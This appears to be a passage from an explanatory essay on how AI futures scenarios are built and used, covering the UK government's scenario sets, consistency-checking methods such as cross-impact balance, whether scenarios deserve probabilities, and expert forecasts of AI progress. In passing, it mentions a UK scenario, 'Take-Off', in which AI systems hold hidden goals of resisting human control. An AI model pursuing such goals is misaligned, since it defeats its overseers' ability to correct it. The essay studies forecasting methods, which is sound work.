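2. The team gave each of the five an axis with two extreme outcomes, such as "controlled access" and "open access". It called this an "unrealistically binary simplification". Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
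3. The team tested each outcome against every other and dropped combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. That left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five that they found sufficiently diverse and interesting.
5. The team wrote the stories and put back the detail that the two-ended axes had removed.

The consistency test removed 19 combinations and the vote removed another eight. The finished scenarios have scores from 1 to 5 on each axis, and 12 of the 25 scores are between the two ends. The consistency test only covered extremes, so it didn't directly check the mixtures that appear in the stories. A scenario with moderately capable AI and moderate use, such as "AI 'Wild West'", needs checking again after it is written.

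Selection can also leave an unintended pattern in a set. Of the 2023 scenarios, the two with the most open access to AI score 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with the most restricted access score 4 or 5. An official who used this set might conclude that closed models are safe, which the method did not establish. Similarly, no scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. GO-Science also deliberately left out largely favourable futures, even though they could have been consistent, because it wanted scenarios that would challenge policymakers and assumed no new action by the UK government.

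The UK government published a new set of scenarios in June 2026 and made labour displacement a sixth axis, because the original axis for use had covered both how widely people use AI and what happens to their jobs. This separates two scenarios that would otherwise look much alike. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks and companies use it heavily, but in the first many new jobs appear and in the second a large share of office workers lose their jobs. The team also moved constraints such as chip supply from the access axis to the capability axis, which they affect more directly. Two ends on each of six axes would give 64 combinations. The new set also no longer pairs restricted access with safety, since in "Take-Off" access is restricted and the systems have hidden goals of resisting human control.

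### What four rules can and cannot do

The Centre for Future Generations chose nine yes-or-no factors, partly because it judged them to be fairly independent of one another. Nine such factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The Centre published four rules for discarding some of these combinations. The table shows the result of applying these rules one after another.

| Combination discarded | The Centre's reason | Combinations left |
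|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no method for aligning very advanced AI | Alignment is less critical if AI doesn't become highly capable | 384 |
| Escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research | AI would not become a national security priority | 320 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a treaty | These can't all be true at present | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy | 210 |

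The printed rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations, or 41%. The Centre then grouped these into about ten types and wrote five scenarios. The team decided through discussion which types were "must-haves" and which differences were too small to deserve a story. Its judgement reduced the number by a factor of about forty, compared with about two and a half for the rules.

Only the third rule resembles a logical contradiction. The rule about rivalry is a debatable causal claim, since governments can race towards a capability they only expect. The United States started building an atomic bomb before anyone was certain it would work.

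The other two rules concern relevance. The Centre writes that open-weight models without large-scale misuse are not unlikely. It excluded them to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because misuse matters more for policy. This is reasonable for a set meant to prepare governments for trouble, but it means the set is not evidence that open models lead to disaster. Applied literally, the alignment rule even excludes the world of April 2025, which had neither automated AI research nor a method for aligning very advanced AI.

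A small slip in a definition can change which scenarios a rule removes without changing any of the totals. In the Centre's table of factors, the US lead is "narrow" if the leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one, but in the explanation of the third rule, it is narrow if the US is at least one year ahead. In both places, a clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of all competitors.

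If there is no treaty and an American company is two years ahead of everyone, the US lead isn't narrow under the table's definition, so the rule keeps this world. Under the explanation's definition, the lead is narrow and the rule deletes the world. If a Chinese company is two years ahead instead, the results are reversed, provided that the table's "less than one year" includes negative leads. The rule removes 40 of the 320 remaining combinations under either definition. But the table's definition leaves out worlds where a Chinese company pulls away from its rivals, while the explanation's leaves out worlds where an American company does, which is the starting point of many well-known AI stories.

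The fourth rule has a similar mistake. The Centre says it left out open models *without* misuse, but the accompanying formula excludes open models where the guardrails against misuse *fail*. The total is again 210, but the formula would delete the stories the Centre wanted to keep. The guardrails factor also covers closed models and biological design tools, so it is an odd measure of whether people misuse open models. These mistakes probably did little harm, because people, not a program, chose the final scenarios. Readers can find them only because the Centre published its rules, which few scenario authors do.

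After the grouping, 20 outside experts commented on the drafts, and some of their comments led to changes in the set. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Experts pointed out that rivals might instead settle into a long, tense coexistence, so the scenario now has both endings. The conflict ending, "Hot War", involves an invasion of Taiwan, a factor the Centre had considered but left out of its nine, so no rule covered whether the invasion was consistent with the rest of the story. All five scenarios in the published set, CFG's *The future of AI*, have two endings. An author who builds scenarios this way should check them again after the last revision.

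### Scoring causes

Striking out pairs works well for outright contradictions but less well when one factor only makes another more or less likely. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published a method for these cases, called cross-impact balance, in 2006. His *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) explains how it works.

Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, often from −3 to +3. For any combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the states of the other factors. A combination is consistent if every state in it scores at least as high as the alternatives to it. Ties are allowed. In symbols, the chosen state *z* of each factor *j* has to satisfy

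Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every alternative state *l*,

where Cᵢⱼ is the score that factor *i* gives to a state of factor *j*.

Here is a small example with three factors and invented scores. AI research is automated quickly or slowly, rivalry between the great powers is high or low, and a treaty limiting AI either exists or doesn't.

| This state… | …pushes towards fast research | …towards high rivalry | …towards a treaty |
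|---|---|---|---|
| Fast research | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow research | – | −1 | −1 |
| High rivalry | +2 | – | −2 |
| Low rivalry | −1 | – | +2 |
| Treaty | −2 | −1 | – |
| No treaty | +1 | +1 | – |

The opposite state always gets the opposite sign, so high rivalry gives +2 to fast research and −2 to slow research. Fast research slightly favours a treaty, on the assumption that rapid progress frightens governments.

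One possible combination is fast research, high rivalry and no treaty. Fast research gets +2 from high rivalry and +1 from the absence of a treaty, a total of +3. High rivalry also gets +3. A treaty would get +1 from fast research and −2 from high rivalry, a total of −1, so "no treaty" gets +1. Each state therefore has the combined support of the other two. The next table gives the totals for all eight combinations. A positive total favours the state named at the top of the column, a negative total favours its opposite, and zero is a tie.

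| Combination | Fast research | High rivalry | Treaty | Does it support itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, no treaty | +3 | +3 | −1 | Yes |
| Fast, high, treaty | 0 | +1 | −1 | No, the treaty collapses |
| Fast, low, no treaty | 0 | +3 | +3 | No, rivalry rises and a treaty forms |
| Fast, low, treaty | −3 | +1 | +3 | No, research slows and rivalry rises |
| Slow, high, no treaty | +3 | 0 | −3 | No, research speeds up |
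| Slow, high, treaty | 0 | −2 | −3 | No, rivalry falls and the treaty collapses |
| Slow, low, no treaty | 0 | 0 | +1 | No, a treaty forms |
| Slow, low, treaty | −3 | −2 | +1 | Yes |

Only two combinations are consistent, an arms race with no rules and slow progress under a treaty between powers that get along. Neither is surprising, but the method can also reveal effects that don't appear in any single score. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people each agree, disagree or have no opinion on a question, which gives 243 combinations. Only two of these are consistent, and in both, two of the people, Tom and Ray, share the same opinion although neither directly influences the other.

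The results can depend heavily on one score. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they were rivals, so −2 may be too strong for the effect of high rivalry on a treaty. If the score is −1, the total for a treaty under fast research and high rivalry is 0, a tie, and both versions of the arms race, with and without a treaty, become consistent. If the score is 0, that total rises to +1 and the arms race without a treaty drops out. The two remaining scenarios both include a treaty. A reader who saw only these two might think that some agreement was practically certain, even though this result came from changing one judgement by two points.

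Weimer-Jehle has a measure that can help detect this. For each factor, the analyst takes the gap between the score of the chosen state and that of the best alternative. The smallest gap is the scenario's consistency. In the original example it is 2 for both surviving scenarios, and the treaty is the weakest factor in each (+1 against −1). Because the opposite states have opposite signs, changing one score by a point also moves the other by a point, which closes a gap of 2. Anyone who publishes scenarios made this way should therefore report the gaps too, or at least test the effect of moving each score by a point.

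Adding up scores can't capture cases where one factor's effect depends on another. For example, a treaty might slow research only if inspectors can verify that companies obey it. If the analyst adds separate scores for treaties and inspections, the treaty's score counts the same whether or not inspectors can verify compliance.

### A test on the climate storylines

In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) used cross-impact balance to examine the four storylines behind the IPCC's 2000 emissions scenarios. They found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive futures. A large international team had years to prepare the storylines, so the result suggests that experience and care do not guarantee consistency.

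The finding about carbon-intensive futures also shows that consistency is weak evidence of likelihood. Emissions growth slowed soon after the study appeared. A scenario in which the world runs on coal can be very consistent, because coal companies, jobs and weak climate policies reinforce one another, but it may still not happen. The scores reflect what experts believe about causes at the time, which can become outdated when a technology such as solar power gets much cheaper.

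### Larger sets and computer-generated ones

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied morphological analysis to AI on a much larger scale. It used 14 factors, including how fast AI improves, who develops it and how strongly countries compete, each with three or four possible conditions, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper's stated total is 47 conditions, but the numbers multiplied add up to 46.) In a survey, 79 people rated how likely the conditions were and 42 rated their impact. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions and used a clustering program to group similar pairs into scenarios.

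The study is more useful as a record of what people in the field expected than as a test of consistency. Kilian and colleagues say they removed logically inconsistent pairs of conditions, but their only example is a condition paired with itself. They also told respondents to rate each condition independently, so the ratings don't directly show which conditions can occur together. For example, an arms race had a likelihood rating of 67, weak governance 44 and strong governance 43. Averaging gives 55.5 for an arms race with weak governance and 55 for one with strong governance, as if the strength of governance made almost no difference to an arms race. They did look for dependencies in correlations between the ratings, but two ratings can rise together without either condition making the other more likely.

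Other researchers use AI to help with the judging. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how human technology might look from space in the distant future, used a language model to write arguments for and against the consistency of each pair. People then scored the pairs from 0 to 3 and kept those that scored 2 or 3. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines cross-impact balance with panels of experts simulated by AI. This could make it easier to fill in a large table of scores and redo it when circumstances change. But simulated experts may have learned from the same texts and so repeat the same mistakes, and twenty of them could then be less informative than five people who disagree.

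Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that both methods mainly describe how the world ends up and explain little of how it got there. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) extends the scoring to several periods. Abdelwahed and colleagues went further by writing a program that builds sequences of events. The analyst supplies a starting situation, a list of possible events with the conditions for each, and rules like the one about the embargo. The program searches every sequence up to a fixed length and returns one scenario for each outcome it can reach.

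The researchers tested the program on relations among six countries, starting from 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. The program returned eight scenarios, which together included wars between five of the 15 pairs. Three wars broke out among these countries in the following five years, all between pairs the program had included. Picking five pairs at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. Picking the pairs that were already hostile would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also wrote their rules after the wars had happened. A second trial, on shipping through the Suez Canal, included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

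None of this is about AI, but the approach would suit AI scenarios, where much depends on whether safeguards arrive before or after the systems that need them. It would also be a useful check on stories written by language models, which, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, read smoothly but often don't stay consistent.

### Consistent and still wrong

A set can pass all these tests and still share a mistaken assumption, which comparing the scenarios with one another won't reveal. The UK government says its 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more. It acknowledges this could be wrong, for example if laws and habits keep companies from using very capable systems, in which case fewer people might lose their jobs. It also says a lack of computing power and energy could limit the use of AI in many futures.

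Defenders of systematic methods can reply that the methods at least make such assumptions visible. In a cross-impact table, the link between capability and use is a number that a sceptic can change before recomputing the scenarios, while in an ordinary story it may be easy to miss. This is a good reply for factors in the table, but not for those that nobody thought to include. For those, it seems better to have separate groups with different views choose the factors and fill in the scores, and then to check what all the finished scenarios have in common and what evidence supports it.

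Another objection is that removing inconsistent combinations also removes surprises, because the world can spend years in a state that doesn't support itself. In the invented example, slow research with low rivalry and no treaty is ruled out because the other factors favour a treaty by a single point. But treaties can take a decade to negotiate, and a government that had discarded this combination would have no plan for those years. Analysts can account for such cases by treating unstable combinations as stages on the way to a stable one.

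The problem is more serious for people trying to guard against disasters. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are unsuitable for assessing risk, because a risk assessor usually wants an estimate that may be too high but is never too low. These versions drop combinations that experts think are unlikely to hold together, even though one of those combinations may be the most damaging.

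One remedy is to keep the consistent scenarios and then add shocks to them. GO-Science listed "wildcards", more radical outcomes, for each of its five uncertainties, and recommended testing plans against unexpected shocks. When a combination fails the consistency test, authors can also look for an explanation of how it could happen, and restore it if they find a good one. To keep fast research, high rivalry and a treaty in the same scenario, they would have to explain why the treaty lasts, for example because an accident frightened both governments.

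## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

Even a consistent scenario can be very unlikely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely if the steps before it have happened. The chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step is 90% likely, the chance rises to about 35%. For the scenario to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

This kind of multiplication can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above half. Similarly,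 if AI systems automate coding sooner than expected, the next step in an AI scenario becomes more likely. The 11% is also the chance of only one route, and AI systems could take over AI research by another.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Each added detail makes a story less likely, but it often makes readers think the story more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they describe an experiment at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average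 estimate was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, and their average estimate was 0.47%.

The invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every world with both events is also a world with the suspension. But the invasion gives the suspension a cause, and people find an event easier to believe when they can see how it would come about. Each participant saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Someone who reads a single AI scenario usually has no second version to compare it with either.

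Tversky and Kahneman found that the wording of a question can reduce the error. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, about two thirds of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many out of 100 men were in each group, only about a quarter made the error. A scenario author could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 worlds that start like ours and say how many would follow the story.

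Dividing an event into cases also raises its judged probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the separate ones added up to 53%, further from the true figure of about 8%. Listing cases reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten, which raises their estimate even when it was already too high.

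Philip Tetlock tested what scenarios do to experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists judged the possible futures of Canada, which might have lost Quebec, and of Japan's economy. They gave probabilities before and after working through stories of how each future could come about, with the broad outcomes divided into more specific ones. Afterwards, their probabilities for outcomes that excluded one another summed to well over one. For example, an expert might start with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up, then read about three ways it could happen and find each 15% likely. That makes 45%, and if the expert still thinks Canada is 80% likely to survive, the total is 125%. (These figures are invented.)

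The exercises most affected the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were normally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea and more easily dismissed scenarios that didn't fit it. But the foxes took each scenario seriously and gave too much probability to too many of them, and the exercises did not make the forecasts more accurate. This is worrying for scenario planning, because open-minded people are its intended audience. The mistake was visible only because the experts had written down probabilities that could be added up.

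### The case against numbers

Many scenario planners refuse to give probabilities. In the approach taught at Oxford, a good scenario is "plausible, not probable", and Ramirez and colleagues write that companies use scenarios where nobody can judge what is probable, a condition planners call deep uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to count.

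The IPCC's 2000 Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES) gave no probabilities either, and the UK's Government Office for Science gives none for its AI scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the newest set of climate scenarios, omit them for a more practical reason. Other researchers have produced emissions projections with probabilities, but these depend on choices of method and subjective judgements that many in the field don't share. The team leaves likelihood for others to study once the scenarios exist.

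A probability can also look more exact than the knowledge behind it. "There is a 14% chance of rapid progress" sounds like a measurement, even if it is an average of guesses between 2% and 50%. Planners fear, too, that numbers will lead people to ignore most of the scenarios. A manager who hears that three scenarios have chances of 25%, 50% and 25% may plan for the middle one and forget the other two, although together they are just as likely. Leaving the numbers out doesn't fully prevent this, since readers also tend to treat the middle of three unlabelled scenarios as the forecast.

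Another objection is that a scenario may depend on what its reader decides. A government deciding whether to sign an AI treaty, for example, can't treat the chance of that treaty as a fact about the world. This is a good argument against giving such a scenario a single probability, but it doesn't rule out separate probabilities for what would follow from signing and from refusing.

### The exchange in *Nature*

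The best-known argument about whether to give scenarios probabilities took place in *Nature* in 2001. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, complained that the SRES team had published its scenarios without saying how likely they were. He argued that policymakers have to weigh risks, so they would assign probabilities themselves, despite knowing less about the scenarios than the people who had built them.

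Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two leading SRES authors, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements and observed frequencies. Future emissions depend on social choices that no one can repeat, and on factors that influence one another. Probabilities for emissions would only be experts' opinions, which Grübler and Nakicenovic feared would hide the uncertainty.

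Schneider's prediction came true within weeks. In July 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, which treated the SRES scenarios as equally likely. They calculated a 90% chance that the world would warm by between 1.7°C and 4.9°C from 1990 to 2100 without climate policy. Weighting each scenario equally gives more weight to the kinds of future for which the modellers happened to write more scenarios.

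The same problem arises with a range given without probabilities. The IPCC's range for warming over that period was 1.4°C to 5.8°C. Someone who considers every temperature in it equally likely gets a 30% chance of more than 4.5°C. Someone who thinks the middle is most likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at both ends, gets 17%. Both readings fit the range, and the readers may not notice that they have made an assumption.

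Leaving out the numbers also makes extreme scenarios easy to misread, as happened when many researchers took RCP8.5 for business as usual.

Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that nobody can obtain these probabilities by counting. But Schneider's case for assigning them anyway seems stronger, because a decision implies a probability even when nobody writes one down. Buying a $1 million safeguard solely to prevent $10 million of damage in one scenario makes sense only if that scenario is at least 10% likely.

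Planners who refuse to give numbers still make some judgements of likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and they expect people to consider their High and Very Low scenarios less likely than the ones in between. Authors who don't trust their own percentages could reasonably compromise by publishing a rough ranking like this in words, with their reasons.

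### What the number is about

A single detailed scenario is a poor candidate for a probability, because the chance that it comes true exactly is practically zero. The chance that something like it happens depends on how closely events must match the scenario, and two people can disagree about that chance just because they require different degrees of similarity.

A probability for *AI 2027* as a whole would mix serious predictions with details added to complete the story. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely course for the main developments, such as government involvement and whether the AI systems' goals match what people want. He says they also had to fill in details they knew were unlikely, including the specific goals the AI systems end up with.

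A better way is to divide all possible outcomes into classes that don't overlap and give each class a probability. The probabilities must then sum to one, which provides a check against the error that Tetlock's experts made. Each scenario is only an example of its class, so the probability applies to the whole class. The UK government's 2026 set groups its five scenarios under three trajectories, in which progress in AI capabilities by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. If the boundaries between the trajectories were clear, an analyst could give each one a probability without judging whether the "Slow Burn" scenario is right about jobs and security.

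Probabilities don't have to add up to 100% when scenarios can happen together. Some authors describe their scenarios as "not mutually exclusive", which means this applies to them. Take three invented scenarios for 2035: AI displaces many office workers (50%), powerful models are free for anyone to download (40%), and the great powers sign a treaty on AI (30%). The total can be 120% because all three could happen in the same world. It means that, on average, 1.2 of these scenarios would come true. Scaling the figures down to total 100% would cut the chance of displacement from 50% to 42% for no reason. If a set of scenarios covers every possible outcome and some of them can overlap, their probabilities must add up to more than 100%.

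The analyst can instead list every combination of developments. Three yes-or-no developments make eight combinations, from none of them to all three, and their probabilities sum to one. But the nine factors that the Centre for Future Generations used would make 512 combinations, far too many to judge one by one. So in practice the analyst has to choose the one or two dimensions that matter most and put probabilities on those.

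### What experts expect of AI by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute chose a single dimension, the capability of AI systems at the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe three levels of progress:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
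- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and completes years of research in months or even days.

An ability counts only if the AI system is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it counts even if laws or habits keep people from using it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, members of four groups gave the probability that each level would best match the world. The table shows the averages.

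| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts from industry and policy | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Each row sums to 100%, apart from rounding, and the researchers contacted participants whose answers didn't. The classes cover every outcome because each world is assigned to its "best match", so a world with even less progress than the slow description still counts as slow. The 38.6% is therefore not the chance that AI does everything in the slow description.

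The groups' averages are close together, but estimates vary widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave slow progress a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. This supports the complaint about false precision, but publishing the spread as well as the average would address it.

The institute's monthly panel expected faster progress. In a wave that ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026, its experts' median probabilities were 24% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid, compared with 30%, 50% and 10% among experts in the other survey. Neither set sums to 100% because each median can come from a different person. The panel's median for rapid progress was twice as high, perhaps because different people answered or because the panel answered later. Expectations may well have risen since. According to the Forecasting Research Institute,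 one model's time horizon had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May 2026, already close to the median expert forecast for the end of the year.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose each level in 2030, but first reported the answers as the probability of each level. The two quantities differ. An expert who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and another who sees a 30% chance that everyone will might both answer 30%, although the first is confident that most panelists will not choose it. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow.

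### Using stories and forecasts together

J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock argued in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that scenario planning and forecasting can make up for each other's weaknesses. Scenarios help people imagine distant futures but don't indicate which is coming, while forecasters do best on precise questions about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore propose starting with scenarios, then writing clusters of short-term questions whose answers would be early evidence for one scenario over another. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and planners update their view of the scenarios as the actual answers come in.

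Here is how this could work for AI, with invented figures. A planner gives slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 chances of 40%, 45% and 15%. One short-term question is whether, by the end of 2027, an AI system will run a month-long research project without help. The planner thinks this has a 20% chance if progress is going to be slow, 50% if moderate and 90% if rapid. The overall chance is then

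0.40 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.44.

If the project happens, each scenario's new probability is its share of that 44%, so slow falls to 18%, moderate rises to 51% and rapid rises to 31%. If it doesn't happen, rapid falls to 3% and slow rises to 57%. The planner can also check the 44% before 2027 by comparing it with good forecasters' estimates. If they give the project a 70% chance, the planner has to change either the probabilities of the three scenarios or the beliefs about what each would look like in 2027.

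Metaculus and FLI (the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI) tried a similar combination. They built four scenarios set in 2030, and workshop teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters then estimated probabilities for specific questions. An average of only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warn against treating the figures as fully authoritative.

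Forecasters can also take a scenario as given and estimate what would happen in it, as in METR's pilot survey. Karger and colleagues used estimates of this kind and found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they disagree about how capable AI will become. So even if everyone agreed on the probability of rapid progress, most of the disagreement about growth and jobs would remain.

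The answers also allow a consistency check. The median economist expected annual growth for 2025–2029 of 2.0% with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities in the table gives about 2.5%, the same as the median forecast made without any assumption about AI. Medians don't have to combine this neatly, but a large gap would have suggested that people hadn't connected their scenarios with their forecasts.

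An unlikely scenario can contribute most of the risk of a disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The panel's median probabilities in early 2026 were 24% for slow progress and 20% for rapid progress, so slow progress contributes about half a percentage point to the total risk and rapid progress contributes two points. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from two surveys, but it shows why planning only for the most likely scenario is a mistake and why a planner needs at least approximate probabilities for the others.

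Probabilities matter very little for questions where the forecast hardly changes between scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel expects people's average life satisfaction in 2040 to be about 5.5 or 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, across most groups and levels of progress. But the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress, so someone planning pensions has much more reason to care which scenario is likelier.

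### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

The confusion over *AI 2027* concerned a forecast's mode, which is the single most likely year, and its median, which is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, as AGI forecasts usually do. The figures below are invented.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
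| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 25% |
| 2028 | 14% | 39% |
| 2029 | 10% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 83% chance that AGI arrives in another year or never. The mode also depends on how the years are grouped. If the groups are 2026–2027, 2028–2030, and later or never, their chances are 25%, 32% and 43%, so the group containing 2027 is the least likely.

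Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 that 2027 was their mode when they published the scenario and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024 and moved to 2028 two months before publication. The team kept 2027 in the story because it still seemed plausible and rewriting would have taken a lot of time.

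Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The AI Futures Project complains that *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that its members had been confident about 2027. Several newspapers also exaggerated the team's change of mind by comparing the old mode with a new median. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to December 2030, which is about two and a half years after the middle of 2028, his earlier median year, but three and a half years after the middle of 2027, the earlier mode.

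The newspapers got this wrong, but the authors made the mistake easy to make. They put a year in the title, described their goal as "predictive accuracy" and, as they admit, did not report their medians very prominently. The text did include the uncertainty, but a reader who remembers only the title will remember the date without it. A line near the top with figures like those in the table's last column would have helped more than the later note. With the invented figures, it would have put the chance of AGI arriving at one in four by the end of 2027 and a little better than even by the end of 2030.

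## What makes an AI scenario useful for a decision?

A scenario helps with a decision only if it could change the choice, either by exposing a weakness in the favoured plan or by suggesting an option nobody had considered. Knowing that a scenario has a one-in-four chance isn't enough to decide what to do about it, and even a likely, well-written scenario doesn't help if it leaves every option ranked as before.

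### Ways to use a scenario

Suppose a government plans an agency to inspect the most advanced AI systems, with the power to order companies to switch them off. Officials could test the plan by imagining the agency in "Open Frontier", one of the UK government's 2026 scenarios, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier and models that anyone can download are not far behind the best. If the agency were designed to inspect five large companies, it would miss much of the danger in that scenario.

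In a contingency plan, officials decide in advance how they would respond to an event. The UK government suggests looking for three kinds of shock: a policy that people expected to work fails, a trend stops, or something unexpected happens. Its example of a failed policy is that nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use. Its example of a surprise is a pleasant one, in which the whole world supports the same safety standards. The agency could be unprepared for that too, if it had no inspectors to lend to an international body.

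Backcasting starts from a desired future and works back to the present. If inspections must be running by 2030 and inspectors need two years of training, the agency must start hiring them by 2028. RAND (2025) piloted a version for AI governance that adds a historical perspective. The desired future also has to last. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 63% over a century, so a plan that only holds annual risk at a low level eventually fails.

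In a role-playing exercise, people act as governments and companies and respond to one another's moves. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that this is useful because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, so the plot can't depend on somebody ignoring their own interests. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games about AI races. International agreements and doubts about whether they would hold were recurring themes. This is evidence about how players behave under one set of rules, and real leaders may be prouder, angrier or more cautious than the players.

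### Why the UK leaves its own policies out

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents a set of scenarios from 2023 that include no policy intervention by the UK government. It explains that policymakers need to test new ideas against different futures. If a scenario included a large retraining programme, officials could not use it to see what happens without one, and they might count the programme's benefits twice. Leaving policy out also lets two departments with opposing proposals use the same scenarios.

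The rule makes the later parts of some scenarios hard to believe. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment rises to recession levels, only half of those who lose jobs to AI find new ones, and AI becomes the decisive political issue. A real government would almost certainly act before then. Comparing a new policy with this scenario therefore exaggerates the policy's benefit, just as comparisons with RCP8.5 exaggerated the benefits of climate policies. Officials can reduce the problem by also comparing the policy with what ministers would probably do anyway.

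The rule is also hard to apply consistently. In "Augmented Growth", allied countries agree on safety standards and AI transforms public services. The UK is one of those allies and runs most of its own public services, so the story seems to require some British decisions. If an official wanted to test whether to join such an agreement, part of the answer would already be built into the scenario.

The rule does less damage in Britain than it would in the United States. The scenarios still include action by other governments, as in "Take-Off", where the leading American companies partner with their government and China nationalises its AI industry. No British policy is likely to determine how fast AI advances worldwide, so leaving British policy out doesn't much distort how the scenarios describe that pace. If American officials left out their own government, they would omit one of the main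 influences on the outcome.

### What governments report having done

The UK government says departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This claim relies on the account of the office that produced them. The government describes only one user in detail, the Department of Health and Social Care, in a case study that the department's staff provided.

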